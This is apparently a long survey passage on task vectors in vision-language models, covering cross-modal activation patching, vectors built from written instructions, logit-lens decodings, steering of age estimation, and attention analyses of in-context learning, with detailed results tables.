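Patching in the task vector, a single list of numbers at one position, beat prompting with the same kind of text demonstrations by 14 points on LLaVA-v1.5, 22 on Mantis-Fuyu and 33 on Idefics2. With 600 test queries, the sampling error of each average is about two points, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

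This advantage is specific to the cross-modal case. With image demonstrations, patching did worse than prompting on all six tasks for Idefics2. A single vector lost some of what the model could get from the image demonstrations directly. The large gains with text demonstrations are therefore due as much to prompting working badly as to the vector working well.

The individual tasks give a less even picture than the averages:

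| Task | Most common answer | LLaVA, text prompting | LLaVA, text patching | Idefics2, text prompting | Idefics2, text patching | Idefics2, image prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Currency | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Scientific name | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Young | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
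| Colour | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Flavour | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

On LLaVA-v1.5, patching scored lower than prompting on two tasks, flavours and names for young animals. On both, the patched model scored exactly what it would have by always giving the most common answer, so there is no sign that the vector conveyed these tasks. Always giving the most common answer scores zero on capitals and scientific names, so the patched scores of 0.31 and 0.26 on those tasks are much clearer evidence of transfer.

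Luo and colleagues also conclude that text demonstrations, when patched, can outperform image demonstrations. On Idefics2, patching leads image prompting by eight points, but the whole lead comes from one task, naming young animals, where patching scored 0.62 and image prompting 0.12. On the other five tasks, patching averages 0.48 and image prompting 0.49, and image prompting was clearly better on capitals and currencies. A more cautious reading is that, in a model built to use image demonstrations, a vector from text does about as well as they do, except on one task where they fail. Without that task, patching still leads text prompting by 0.48 to 0.19.

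The prompt format made little difference to the main result. Luo and colleagues repeated the Idefics2 experiment with the template its developers recommend, which labels the turns "User" and "Assistant". Text patching scored 0.54 and text prompting 0.15. The template changed the results more for vectors from image demonstrations, whose average score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Their score on food colours fell from 0.39 to 0.02, but their score on capitals rose from 0.58 to 0.78.

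### Why the same examples fail as a prompt

Idefics2 often failed to follow the pattern when text examples came before an image query, and instead described the image or repeated part of the input. For example, if it saw several countries paired with their capitals and then a flag, it might name the country or describe the flag rather than give the capital. Its answers often resembled those it gave without examples, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the model ignores the text before the image.

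The model must still have formed a task vector, because the states at the colons in the text examples contain the task information that patching uses, and an image that comes later cannot change those states. The failure occurs in the next step, when the task information has to reach the colon after the image and determine the answer. In terms of the earlier split into two functions, G has computed the task vector from the text, but F does not receive it unless patching supplies it.

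Overwriting may also help because the state at the final colon may already be set up to produce a caption by the middle layers, and replacing the state removes that setup. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the first. One way to test them would be to add the vector to the existing state, as Todd and colleagues did in language models, which would leave the caption setup in place.

Idefics2 did use the written demonstrations on at least one task, so ignoring the text cannot be the whole explanation. When asked for an animal's scientific name, it scored 0.03 with the picture alone and 0.41 with written demonstrations in the prompt, almost as much as with image demonstrations. This task is close to captioning, which may make the pattern easier to follow. But the colour of a food is also usually visible in the picture, and text prompting scored only 0.21 on that task, slightly below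 the score for always giving the most common answer.

Wang and Li investigated a similar failure with image demonstrations in two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, by measuring how much the query's last token attends to the answers in the demonstrations. In the middle layers, where the model has linked those answers to the right objects, this attention was close to zero. It rose only in later layers, when the states at the demonstrations no longer represented the task reliably. Wang and Li used different prompts from Luo and colleagues, so their results only indirectly support the finding that a vector inserted near the middle of the network can compensate when prompting fails.

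Written demonstrations followed by a picture are also an unusual prompt. A user who wanted to know a capital could ask for it directly, and Luo and colleagues found that a written instruction can supply a task vector too. The poor score of text prompting is therefore better evidence of how the model works internally than of how well people can use it in practice.

### All combinations of text and image

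Luo and colleagues also inserted vectors from image demonstrations into runs on text queries, the remaining combination of modalities. Every figure here comes from patching and is averaged over the six tasks.

| Demonstrations | Query | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Text | Image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image | Text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |
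| Image | Image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For text queries, vectors from image examples do worse than vectors from text examples, by 23 points on Idefics2 and 9 on Mantis-Fuyu. Vectors from text examples work better for both text and image queries.

The grid also tests whether the representation is shared. If the vectors were tied to one modality, the two combinations with demonstrations and queries of the same kind should together outscore the two mixed ones. On Idefics2, the matched scores add up to 0.96 and the mixed ones to 0.93. On Mantis-Fuyu, the sums are 0.54 and 0.56. Changing the demonstrations from text to images lowers accuracy, and so does changing the query, but a mismatch between them has almost no additional effect. This is better evidence for a shared representation than the comparison with prompting, because all four scores use the same method.

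The text-to-text row also helps explain the errors on images. With a country's name as the query, a vector from text gave the right capital 97 percent of the time on both LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2. With a flag as the query, accuracy fell to 31 percent on LLaVA-v1.5 and 61 percent on Idefics2. The vector evidently specifies the task well enough, so most of the loss must come from the query. Either the model does not recognize the flag or the later layers fail to get the country's identity from the image. For Idefics2, recognition is probably the larger problem, since it named only 71 percent of the capitals even with image demonstrations in its prompt.

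The six tasks may be unfair to image demonstrations, because with a written name the model never has to recognize what a picture shows. Luo and colleagues therefore tried some tasks in which text is the harder form. In one, the model names a company from a description of its logo, such as a white ghost on a yellow background. In others, it identifies cartoon characters and internet memes from descriptions. In the examples they show, prompting with either text or images often produced the wrong company or character, while a vector from image demonstrations led to the right answer. They published no accuracy figures for these tasks, so it is unknown how often image demonstrations would do better on them.

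### Vectors from the underlying language model

Because late-fusion VLMs are built from an already trained language model, Luo and colleagues could study where the shared representation comes from. They gave the same text examples to each VLM and to its original language model, then compared the resulting task vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also inserted the language model's vector into the VLM while it processed an image query.

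| Measure | LLaVA-v1.5 and Vicuna | Idefics2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of their task vectors | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy with the VLM's own vector | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy with the language model's vector | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Vectors for mismatched pairs had an average similarity of 0.58, so a large part of any such vector is not specific to its task. The values of 0.95 and 0.89 are well above this. The accuracies are more striking, because a vector from a model that cannot process images worked at least as well on images as the VLM's own. The one-point difference on Idefics2 is within the sampling error. On LLaVA-v1.5, most of the improvement came from the two tasks on which patching had failed. Accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.33 on names for young animals and from 0.31 to 0.45 on flavours. Both new scores are higher than those for text prompting.

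For late-fusion models, the simplest explanation is that the language model learned to represent "name the capital" and respond to that representation before it was connected to an image encoder. Training on images then had to supply the country in a form that the existing layers could use, and left the rest largely intact. This doesn't explain Mantis-Fuyu, which did not start from a finished language model, yet text vectors still transferred to its image queries. Prior text training can therefore lead to a shared representation, but apparently isn't necessary for one. Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for why VLMs develop it.

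More recent models show a similar transfer for broader skills. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) extracts vectors for step-by-step reasoning from written problems and inserts them into Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 during tests with images. Vectors from the language model raised the average score from 66.6 to 68.3 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8 to 69.0 on InternVL2.5. They helped more, and more consistently, than vectors from the VLMs themselves, which matches the pattern in LLaVA-v1.5. On MathVista and MathVision, two tests of mathematics with images, vectors from GSM8K, a set of written arithmetic problems, raised scores by 0.6 to 2.3 points. The effect is much smaller than on the six tasks, but these models could already attempt the problems, whereas an image of a flag with no instruction does not specify the task.

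A single concept can be transferred in the same way. In 2025, *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* took a direction for "red" from the text-only Gemma-2-9B and applied it to the image tokens of the VLM PaliGemma2-10B to change how the model perceives a yellow-orange image. A task vector instead changes what the model does with an image.

### Questions about ordinary photographs

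The six tasks are artificial, so Luo and colleagues built three more from VQAv2, a dataset of photographs with questions and answers. They picked questions that recur across many photographs: what kind of food is shown, what colour the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding. They then removed the question, so the model had to infer it from the demonstrations. Each image demonstration paired a photograph with its answer. Text demonstrations replaced the photograph with a detailed description written by a larger VLM, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They tested only Idefics2 on these tasks.

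| Method | Food | Shirt colour | Object held | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Image demonstrations, prompting | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Image demonstrations, patching | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Text demonstrations, prompting | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Text demonstrations, patching | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Patching was again the best method, but its lead over text prompting shrank from 33 points to six. With 300 test queries, each average has a sampling error of two to three points, so the three-point difference on held objects could easily be due to chance.

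The lead shrank because prompting worked much better. On these tasks, Idefics2 had no general difficulty applying written demonstrations to a picture, and it did better with them than with image demonstrations. This limits Luo and colleagues' finding that VLMs struggle with cross-modal prompting. A long description may resemble a photograph more than a single word like "Greece" does, which could make the model more likely to treat the picture as the next item in the series. The tasks also involve visible things and don't require the model to know a further fact. Both features changed at once, so the results do not show which one matters. Rerunning the capitals task with descriptions of flags instead of country names would help separate their effects.

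### What patching saves

A patched run saves time and memory because it does not need the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues measured these savings using 30 text demonstrations with the long descriptions, averaging over 100 runs.

| Input | Time per pass | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and query | 2.20 s | 20.02 GB |
| Task vector and query | 0.20 s | 8.21 GB |
| Query alone | 0.19 s | 8.21 GB |

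Patching is 11 times as fast as prompting and uses less than half the memory, and inserting the vector adds almost no overhead. Forming the vector takes about as long as one prompted run, so the method saves time from the second query onwards. Finding the layer to patch takes longer, because testing all 32 layers of Idefics2 on the 180 validation samples requires 5,760 patched runs, or about 19 minutes at 0.20 seconds each. This is far fewer than the 192,000 runs that Hojel and colleagues needed for one task in MAE-VQGAN, and the same layer works for all six tasks.

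The factor of 11 applies to long prompts. The main experiments used five short pairs, which use far fewer tokens, so the saving there would be much smaller. The comparison also assumes that the model reprocesses the demonstrations for every query. Software that runs language models can often store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it. This would reduce the difference in time, but the stored data would still take up memory.

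### Evidence from other experiments and newer models

LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2 date from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on a VLM from 2025 or 2026, so the accuracies above are not reliable estimates for current models. Newer models might follow text examples better when the query is an image, in which case patching would improve accuracy less.

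*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* (Shi, Wei and Inoue, 2026) is the closest repetition, but it uses older models and does not transfer vectors between text and images. It extracts task vectors from three image demonstrations and applies them to new images in IDEFICS-8B, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. The tasks involved attributes such as shape, colour and position, in computer-generated scenes and in photographs. On the ten tasks that combined two attributes in the generated scenes, IDEFICS-8B averaged 0.74 with the demonstrations in its prompt and 0.69 with only the vector.

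In this experiment the vector preserved over 90 percent of the prompted accuracy, while the image vectors of Luo and colleagues preserved just under three quarters on Idefics2. Several differences in method could explain the gap. Shi and colleagues added the vector to the query's last-token state instead of overwriting it, so the information already there about the picture remained available. They also chose the best layer for each task, and their tasks required no knowledge beyond what the picture shows. Their results confirm that VLMs form usable task vectors from image demonstrations, but the experiment did not test transfer from text to images.

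*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests transfer from text to images in recent models, though for concepts instead of tasks. It derives emotion vectors from text and inserts them at the image tokens while a model processes photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 on one set of faces and 4.77 on another, close to the effect of vectors derived from images. If these are natural logarithms, even the smaller increase made the emotion more than 100 times as probable. In InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, the increases were between 1.20 and 2.40.

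The text and image vectors in Qwen3-VL had similar effects, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.24. Transfer therefore does not require the vectors to point in similar directions. Similarities were high in the comparison between VLMs and their language models, but accuracy after patching is more direct evidence of transfer.

A shared task vector also doesn't mean the rest of the computation is shared. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) measured which components of a VLM matter when it performs the same task on text and on images. For counting in Qwen2-VL, the important components were distributed differently across layers and positions for text and for images. Cross-modal patching intervenes only at the final colon, so it can show that text and image demonstrations lead to interchangeable states there even if the model computes those states differently.

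## Making a task vector from a written instruction

Luo and colleagues found that a written instruction, like a set of examples, can produce a usable task vector. They took a vector from the instruction "The capital city of the country:" and inserted it into Idefics2 while the model processed a picture of a flag. The model often named the capital, although it had received no examples and the prompt with the flag did not include the instruction.

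### From a sentence to a vector

In the first run, the model receives only the instruction. All six instructions end with a colon, and the researchers store the hidden state at the colon. They then patch it into the run on the image query, as they do with a vector made from examples. The instruction names no particular country, so the vector cannot contain part of the answer to an earlier query. Hendel and colleagues had needed a dummy query to rule that out. Making the vector requires only one run on a few words, without collecting or labeling examples.

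However, an instruction gives little information about the form of the answer. For currencies, Luo and colleagues used the instruction "The last word of the official currency of the country:", presumably because their labels omit the country, as in "dollar" for "Australian dollar". Five examples would show this convention without explanation.

### Accuracy with and without typos

The table gives the accuracy of instruction vectors on image queries in Idefics2, next to the earlier results for vectors from text examples. For the last two columns, the researchers added typos to the instructions by randomly swapping neighbouring letters within words.

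| Task | Text examples | Instruction | Instruction, one swap | Instruction, two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Currency | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Scientific name | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Young | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Flavour | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

An instruction vector scored 0.39 on average, about twice the 0.18 that Idefics2 reached with text examples in its prompt and higher than the 0.31 for vectors from image examples. Vectors from text examples did better than the instruction vector on every task, by the most on currencies and young animals and by the least on capitals. On flavours, the instruction vector did no better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 0.31.

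The average fell by only about two points with each swap, roughly the size of the sampling error, but the tasks differed widely. Results for currencies and flavours got much worse, while the other four tasks averaged 0.46 without typos, 0.50 with one swap and 0.47 with two. A typo in a key word such as "currency" may do more damage than one in "the", but the published figures don't show where the swaps fell. Luo and colleagues also don't specify whether they counted swaps per word or per instruction, so it is hard to judge how garbled the text was.

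### Comparing an instruction with five examples

Luo and colleagues also report that an instruction vector performs about as well as a vector from five examples. This seems to contradict the table, where text examples lead by 12 points. The two comparisons use different scoring methods and different numbers of prompts to make the vector.

The comparison with five examples ignores letter case, because an instruction cannot easily convey whether the answer should be "Euro" or "euro". Luo and colleagues' published code ignores case only in the experiment that varies the number of examples and combines them with instructions. In the main results, "euro" is an error if the label is "Euro".

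The same code shows that each example vector in the main results is an average of the stored states from 30 prompts, one for each validation sample, with five pairs in each prompt. In the other experiment, a five-example vector comes from a single prompt. So one instruction is about as good as one prompt with five examples when letter case does not matter, and worse than an average over 30 prompts when it does. The published results do not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of letter case.

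Both experiments also score answers leniently. The model generates one token, and the code counts it as correct if the label begins with that token. The token "C" would therefore count as correct for both Cairo and Canberra. This rule applies to every method, so it should affect the absolute scores more than the comparisons between methods.

### Averaging the two vectors

An instruction and a set of examples can also be combined. Luo and colleagues took the average of their vectors, number by number:

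v = (v_examples + v_instruction) / 2

Inserting the average, v, improved on the five-example vector by 18 percent. This probably means 18 percentage points, because the paper elsewhere describes the difference between 0.18 and 0.51 as 33 percent. The average also gave more consistent results across different selections of examples and needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

Their explanation is that the two sources make up for each other's weaknesses. Five examples can be a biased sample. If four of the five animals have young called "calf", for instance, the vector may favour "calf" for every animal. The instruction defines the task without favouring any answer. The examples show the expected format, such as a single word with no introduction. Only the first token counts, so an answer that begins "The capital is" fails even if it then names the right city. The gain cannot come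 from matching letter case, since this experiment ignores it.

Averaging alone could also explain some of the effect. The instruction vector is the same whichever examples the researchers draw, so averaging it with the example vector halves any deviation caused by an unusual selection and cuts the variance to a quarter of the example vector's. This would make results more consistent even if the instruction added little new information. Researchers could test this explanation by averaging the five-example vector with one from a differently worded instruction or from five further examples, and comparing the gains.

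### Whether instructions and examples share a mechanism

Luo and colleagues conclude that VLMs represent a task in a shared way whether a user gives text examples, image examples or an instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about text-only models. It extends the function vectors of Todd and colleagues to instructions, using about 50 text tasks.

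Finding the relevant attention heads requires a prompt that gives no information about the task. Todd and colleagues made one by shuffling the answers in the demonstrations. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with unrelated text of similar length and probability, or with an instruction for another task. They scored the heads as Todd and colleagues did and kept the top 20. In the best models, adding the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

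Only seven of these heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models, and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models, were also among the top 20 for demonstrations. The instruction heads also had weaker individual effects, which suggests that more of the network contributes to working out a task from an instruction.

This does not necessarily conflict with the results in Idefics2, because Luo and colleagues replace the whole hidden state rather than the outputs of particular heads. Different heads could add similar information, so the resulting states might still be interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method misses.

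Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer suited instruction vectors poorly. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. A stronger intervention cannot explain the gain in Idefics2, where the two vectors were averaged, because an average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two.

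Instruction vectors also seem to depend more on a model's training than vectors from demonstrations do. They worked better in models that had gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow requests. Davidson and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model, and found that instruction vectors improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from demonstrations already worked in the base model.

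### An inserted instruction against a written one

In the experiments on the six tasks, the image query's prompt contained no task that conflicted with the vector's. Luo and colleagues also tested prompts that already contained a different task. For example, the prompt might ask for the colour of an umbrella in a photograph, while the inserted vector comes from the question "What does the sign say?" For comparison, they put the second task in a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request. The figures are the proportion of answers that addressed the second task.

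| Setting | Example of a task | System prompt | Inserted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What is in the bowl? | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | Put your answer in quotes. | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Creative | Invent a name for the main character. | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Factual | From which culture does this food originate? | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The inserted vector did better in all four settings, by 10 to 59 points. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, received each answer with both tasks and judged whether the model was trying to address one of them, both or neither. An answer that addressed both counted as a success, so the vector did not have to displace the user's request. The scoring also ignored correctness, so naming the wrong colour would still count as answering a question about colour.

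Counting "both" as a success matters most in the syntax setting, which had only three tasks: writing in capitals, using quotation marks and answering in the JSON data format. An answer can easily be in both capitals and quotation marks, which may be why the system prompt did fairly well there. The creative setting also had only three tasks, so its large difference might not hold for other creative requests.

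Even with this generous scoring, the vector failed in 64 percent of the semantic cases and 58 percent of the factual ones. Patching replaces the state at one position, but the user's question remains in the prompt, where later layers can still use it. In the first version of the study, from 2024, Luo and colleagues observed that insertion tended to fail when the inserted task was harder than the one in the prompt. For example, inserting the task of recognizing a car's logo could fail to override a common task such as naming a colour or reading text.

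Vectors can also do better than written instructions when there is no conflict. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares the two on questions about where objects are in a picture. The vector came from a text-only model and is the mean hidden state at words expressing spatial relations, minus the mean at other words in the same sentences. Adding it raised the accuracy of PaliGemma2-3B from 76.0 to 83.3 percent, while the best of 30 written instructions lowered it to 74.0. The scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so the improvement would be 11 answers. Improvements in counting were smaller and less consistent.

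### Steering a model away from recognizing a face

A written instruction can leave open how the model should carry out a task. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in age estimation. When asked for the age of the person in a photograph, a VLM may recognize a celebrity and give the age it associates with that person instead of judging the face. For example, Gemma 3 estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. Telling the models to ignore what they knew about the person, or to focus on appearance, made no significant difference.

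The researchers therefore changed the activations. They recorded the states at the last token of the prompt in the first half of the layers, which avoided a search for the best single layer. Unlike the instruction vectors of Luo and colleagues, these states came from runs with both the instruction and a photograph. Averaging them over people the model recognized gave t_k, and averaging over people it did not recognize gave t_¬k. During a new run, they shifted the state t as follows:

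t′ = t + α(t_¬k − t_k), with α = 3

They chose the value of α by hand on separate images. The instruction is the same in both averages, so its contribution should largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The remainder should reflect whether the model recognizes the person, along with any other systematic differences between the two groups of photographs.

The table gives the mean error in years. AgeDB contains photographs of celebrities, while FG-Net contains people who are not famous.

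| Model | AgeDB, normal | AgeDB, steered | FG-Net, normal | FG-Net, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

Steering reduced the error in eight of the ten cases. The average reduction across all ten was 10.8 percent, and the largest was 25.4 percent. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 date from 2026, so interventions on this kind of activation can still affect current models. But Gemma 4, the newest and most accurate of the five, did slightly worse on celebrities with steering, and its improvement on other people was well within the margin of error.

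Imgrund and colleagues attribute the gains on FG-Net to false recognition, in which the model mistakes an unknown person for a celebrity. Their measurements only partly support this. They counted how many photographs produced a state typical of recognized people and unusual for unrecognized ones. For Gemma 3 on FG-Net, the count was zero, yet steering reduced the error most in this case. The shift may therefore also correct some other bias in the model's age estimates, such as a tendency to guess too high or too low. Steering with a vector of the same length in a different direction, or comparing recognized and unrecognized people of the same ages, would help test this.

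## How text and image examples become a task representation inside the model

Patching shows that the state at the final colon can carry a task, but not how the model builds that state. Luo and colleagues therefore also tracked the colon's state through the layers of Idefics2 in unmodified runs. Text and image examples produced similar sequences of states. But when researchers tested newer models with ordinary prompts, the models learned much less from image examples than from text examples.

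### Reading a state as a word

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, which nobody can interpret by looking at it. The logit lens, which a writer using the name nostalgebraist described in 2020, translates it into words. Normally only the state after the last layer passes through the output head. The logit lens applies the output head to the state after an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

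Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output head, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary item. An item gets a high score if the state points in the same direction as its row. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After the last layer, p_ℓ is the model's actual prediction, and after earlier layers it is what the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped.

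The lens makes sense because every layer adds to the same running sum, so the direction for "Rome" may already be present several layers before the end. But earlier layers don't have to store information in directions that the output head can read, so the lens can miss information stored in other directions or turn it into an unrelated word.

### From the colon to the task to the answer

Luo and colleagues applied the lens to the last colon in prompts with five text or five image examples, using 100 different sets of examples for each task and modality. In the capitals task, the early layers usually decoded to "auf", a German preposition. Idefics2's colon generally decodes to this token, so the word is unrelated to German or capitals. The middle layers decoded to words such as "headquarters", and the last layers to the names of cities such as Rome.

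The researchers located the transitions by comparing the scores of three tokens at every layer: "auf" for the input, a word such as "capital" for the task, and the correct answer. The input token scored highest in about the first 50 percent of the layers, the task word in the next 40 percent, and the answer in the last 10 percent. In a network of 32 layers, that is roughly 16, 13 and 3 layers. The proportions were about the same for text and image examples.

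This pattern fits the patching results, in which vectors from the middle layers worked best. States from early layers apparently don't yet contain information from the examples, while states from the end of the network already contain the answer to their own query.

However, the comparison ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that at some layer "capital" has a probability of 0.002, "auf" 0.001 and "Rome" 0.0001. The layer would count as part of the task phase because "capital" has about 65 percent of the three tokens' total, even though all three are very unlikely. At layer 18, which is in the task phase, "capital" is not among the five most probable tokens. The phases therefore summarize which kind of information is increasing relative to the others, and their boundaries would probably shift with a different choice of words.

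### What the middle layers decode to

The table lists the five most probable tokens at layer 18 for each task. A dash stands for a token that is not a word.

| Task | Text examples | Image examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | headquarters, cities, city, cidade, centro | headquarters, administr, cities, city, – |
| Currency | currency, currency, dollar, dollars, Currency | currency, –, currency, undefined, dollars |
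| Scientific name | species, genus, habitat, mamm, american | species, genus, mamm, spec, creature |
| Young | pup, babies, baby, called, young | young, species, scriptstyle, animal, teenager |
| Colour | yellow, pink, green, purple, orange | green, yes, yellow, verd, yes |
| Flavour | flavor, taste, mild, flav, tastes | yes, none, anger, cerca, vegetables |

On the first three tasks, text and image examples produce the same top word, which describes the task fairly well. On the other three, the image examples give noisier results. For flavours, no word in the list refers to taste.

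Some of the decodings are possible answers instead of descriptions of the task. For example, the text examples for food colours decode to five colours but not the word "colour". The state may represent the task as a set of likely answers, or it may have retained some of the answers from the examples, and the lens cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A readable decoding is also a poor guide to whether a vector will work. The image vector for young animals decodes to "young", yet when Luo and colleagues patched it in, the model answered only 3 percent of image queries correctly. The vector from written instructions for flavours decodes to "taste" and "tastes" but did no better than always giving the most common answer. The instruction vector for currencies beat that baseline, even though it decodes almost entirely to non-words.

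### States that group by task

Luo and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the states at layer 23, with 30 states for each combination of task and modality. This method arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close. The states at the final colon grouped mainly by task, and those from text and image examples lay together. In a second plot, for the context (the country names, flags and other inputs within the examples), the states grouped by modality.

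The two food tasks did not separate clearly. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because a food's colour and flavour are correlated.

The contrast between the two plots comes partly from the task design. The capitals and currencies tasks use the same countries and flags, and the two animal tasks and the two food tasks also share inputs. There is little reason for the state at a Greek flag to differ between the capitals and currencies tasks, so one would not expect the inputs to form six groups. The separation by modality is more informative, because it shows that the model still represents a flag and a country's name differently at a depth where the states at the colon have become similar.

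The groups at the colon could also reflect the type of answer. The answers are all cities in the capitals task and all colours in the colour task. By layer 23 the model may be preparing to output a city name, and that alone would group the capitals task's states together. A better test would use two tasks with the same type of answer, such as naming a country's capital and naming its largest city.

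A t-SNE plot also doesn't show that the later layers use the differences between the groups. In MAE-VQGAN, the heads whose outputs best separated the tasks performed badly when Hojel and colleagues patched them. The distances between groups in the plot have no fixed meaning, so they can't show how different two tasks are. For Idefics2, the patching experiments show that the state affects the answer, while the lens and the plot help describe what the state contains.

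### The extra recognition step

The noisier decodings match the lower accuracy of vectors from image examples. Luo and colleagues think the cause is the extra step of recognizing a flag before the model can learn much from the pair.

If the only problem with image examples were recognising what they show, they should be about as useful as text when the pictures are easy to identify. Wang and Li tested something close to this in April 2026 with the odd-one-out task described earlier, which presents the same simple shapes as a picture or as a sentence. One object has an unusual colour and another an unusual shape, and the model can work out which one to name only from the examples.

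The researchers made 1,000 problems of each kind and used half of them as queries. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sentences, no examples | Pictures, no examples | Sentences, four examples | Pictures, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 45.2 | 88.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 44.6 | 91.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 48.0 | 89.7 | 78.8 |

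Without examples, the scores for sentences and pictures differ by 2 to 6 points. With four examples, the scores for sentences are 4 to 25 points higher. All four models learned from the pictures, but less than from the sentences.

The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family. For Qwen2.5-VL, it shrank by about 20 points, but eight of those points came from the larger model doing worse on sentences.

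The similar scores without examples suggest, but don't prove, that the models can recognise the shapes well enough. Without examples, a model that recognises everything correctly still has to guess whether to name the colour or the shape, so it should score about 50 percent. But a model that always names the odd colour would also score 50 percent, even if it could not find the odd shape. The errors with examples don't rule out this possibility. Sometimes the models named a colour when the examples required a shape, or the reverse, and sometimes they named the right kind of feature but for the wrong object. Both kinds of error were more common with pictures. Poor recognition could cause the wrong-object errors, so it may still explain part of the gap.

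### Learning the rule and applying it to the query

Wang and Li divide learning from examples into two steps. In task mapping construction, the model works out how each example's answer follows from its image. In task mapping transfer, it applies that rule to the query. They conclude that current models manage construction but often fail at transfer.

Their evidence for construction comes from attention. If the answer in an example is "gray", a model that has processed the example correctly should link that word to the gray object. The researchers measured how much each answer token attended to the object that justified it, to the other odd object and to the rest of the picture. In the middle layers, attention to the correct object rose sharply, even in prompts where the model later answered the query incorrectly.

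Attention weights alone do not show that the model depends on this connection, so Wang and Li also disrupted it by making attention uniform over the image tokens. With four examples, accuracy fell from 69.1 to 45.4 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 78.5 to 52.2 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 72.9 to 50.6 in Gemma-3-12B. These results are close to the 50 percent expected from a model that can still read the query but has no information about which feature to name, which is consistent with the intervention having removed the rule. However, Gemma-3-27B fell from 78.6 percent to zero. It would still have been right about half the time if it had lost only the rule, so the intervention must have damaged something else as well.

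The evidence on transfer comes from the query's last token, which attended to the example answers only in later layers. By then, the answers' attention had shifted away from the objects that justified them, so Wang and Li infer that the model no longer represented the rule reliably.

They found the same timing with ordinary images. For 50 questions from MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering, they marked the region that justified each answer by hand. In the middle layers, the answer tokens typically gave this region three to nine times as much attention as other regions. In Gemma-3-12B, the last token's attention to the examples was around 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20 and around 0.001 from layer 29 onwards.

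The timing of the fading attention is clear, but it does not prove that the model loses the rule. Once an answer token's hidden state contains information from the picture, later layers can use that information without attending to the picture again. Attention may therefore fade only because the hidden state already contains the necessary information. Patching the late states into another run would test more directly whether they still contain the rule.

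### Trying to repair the transfer

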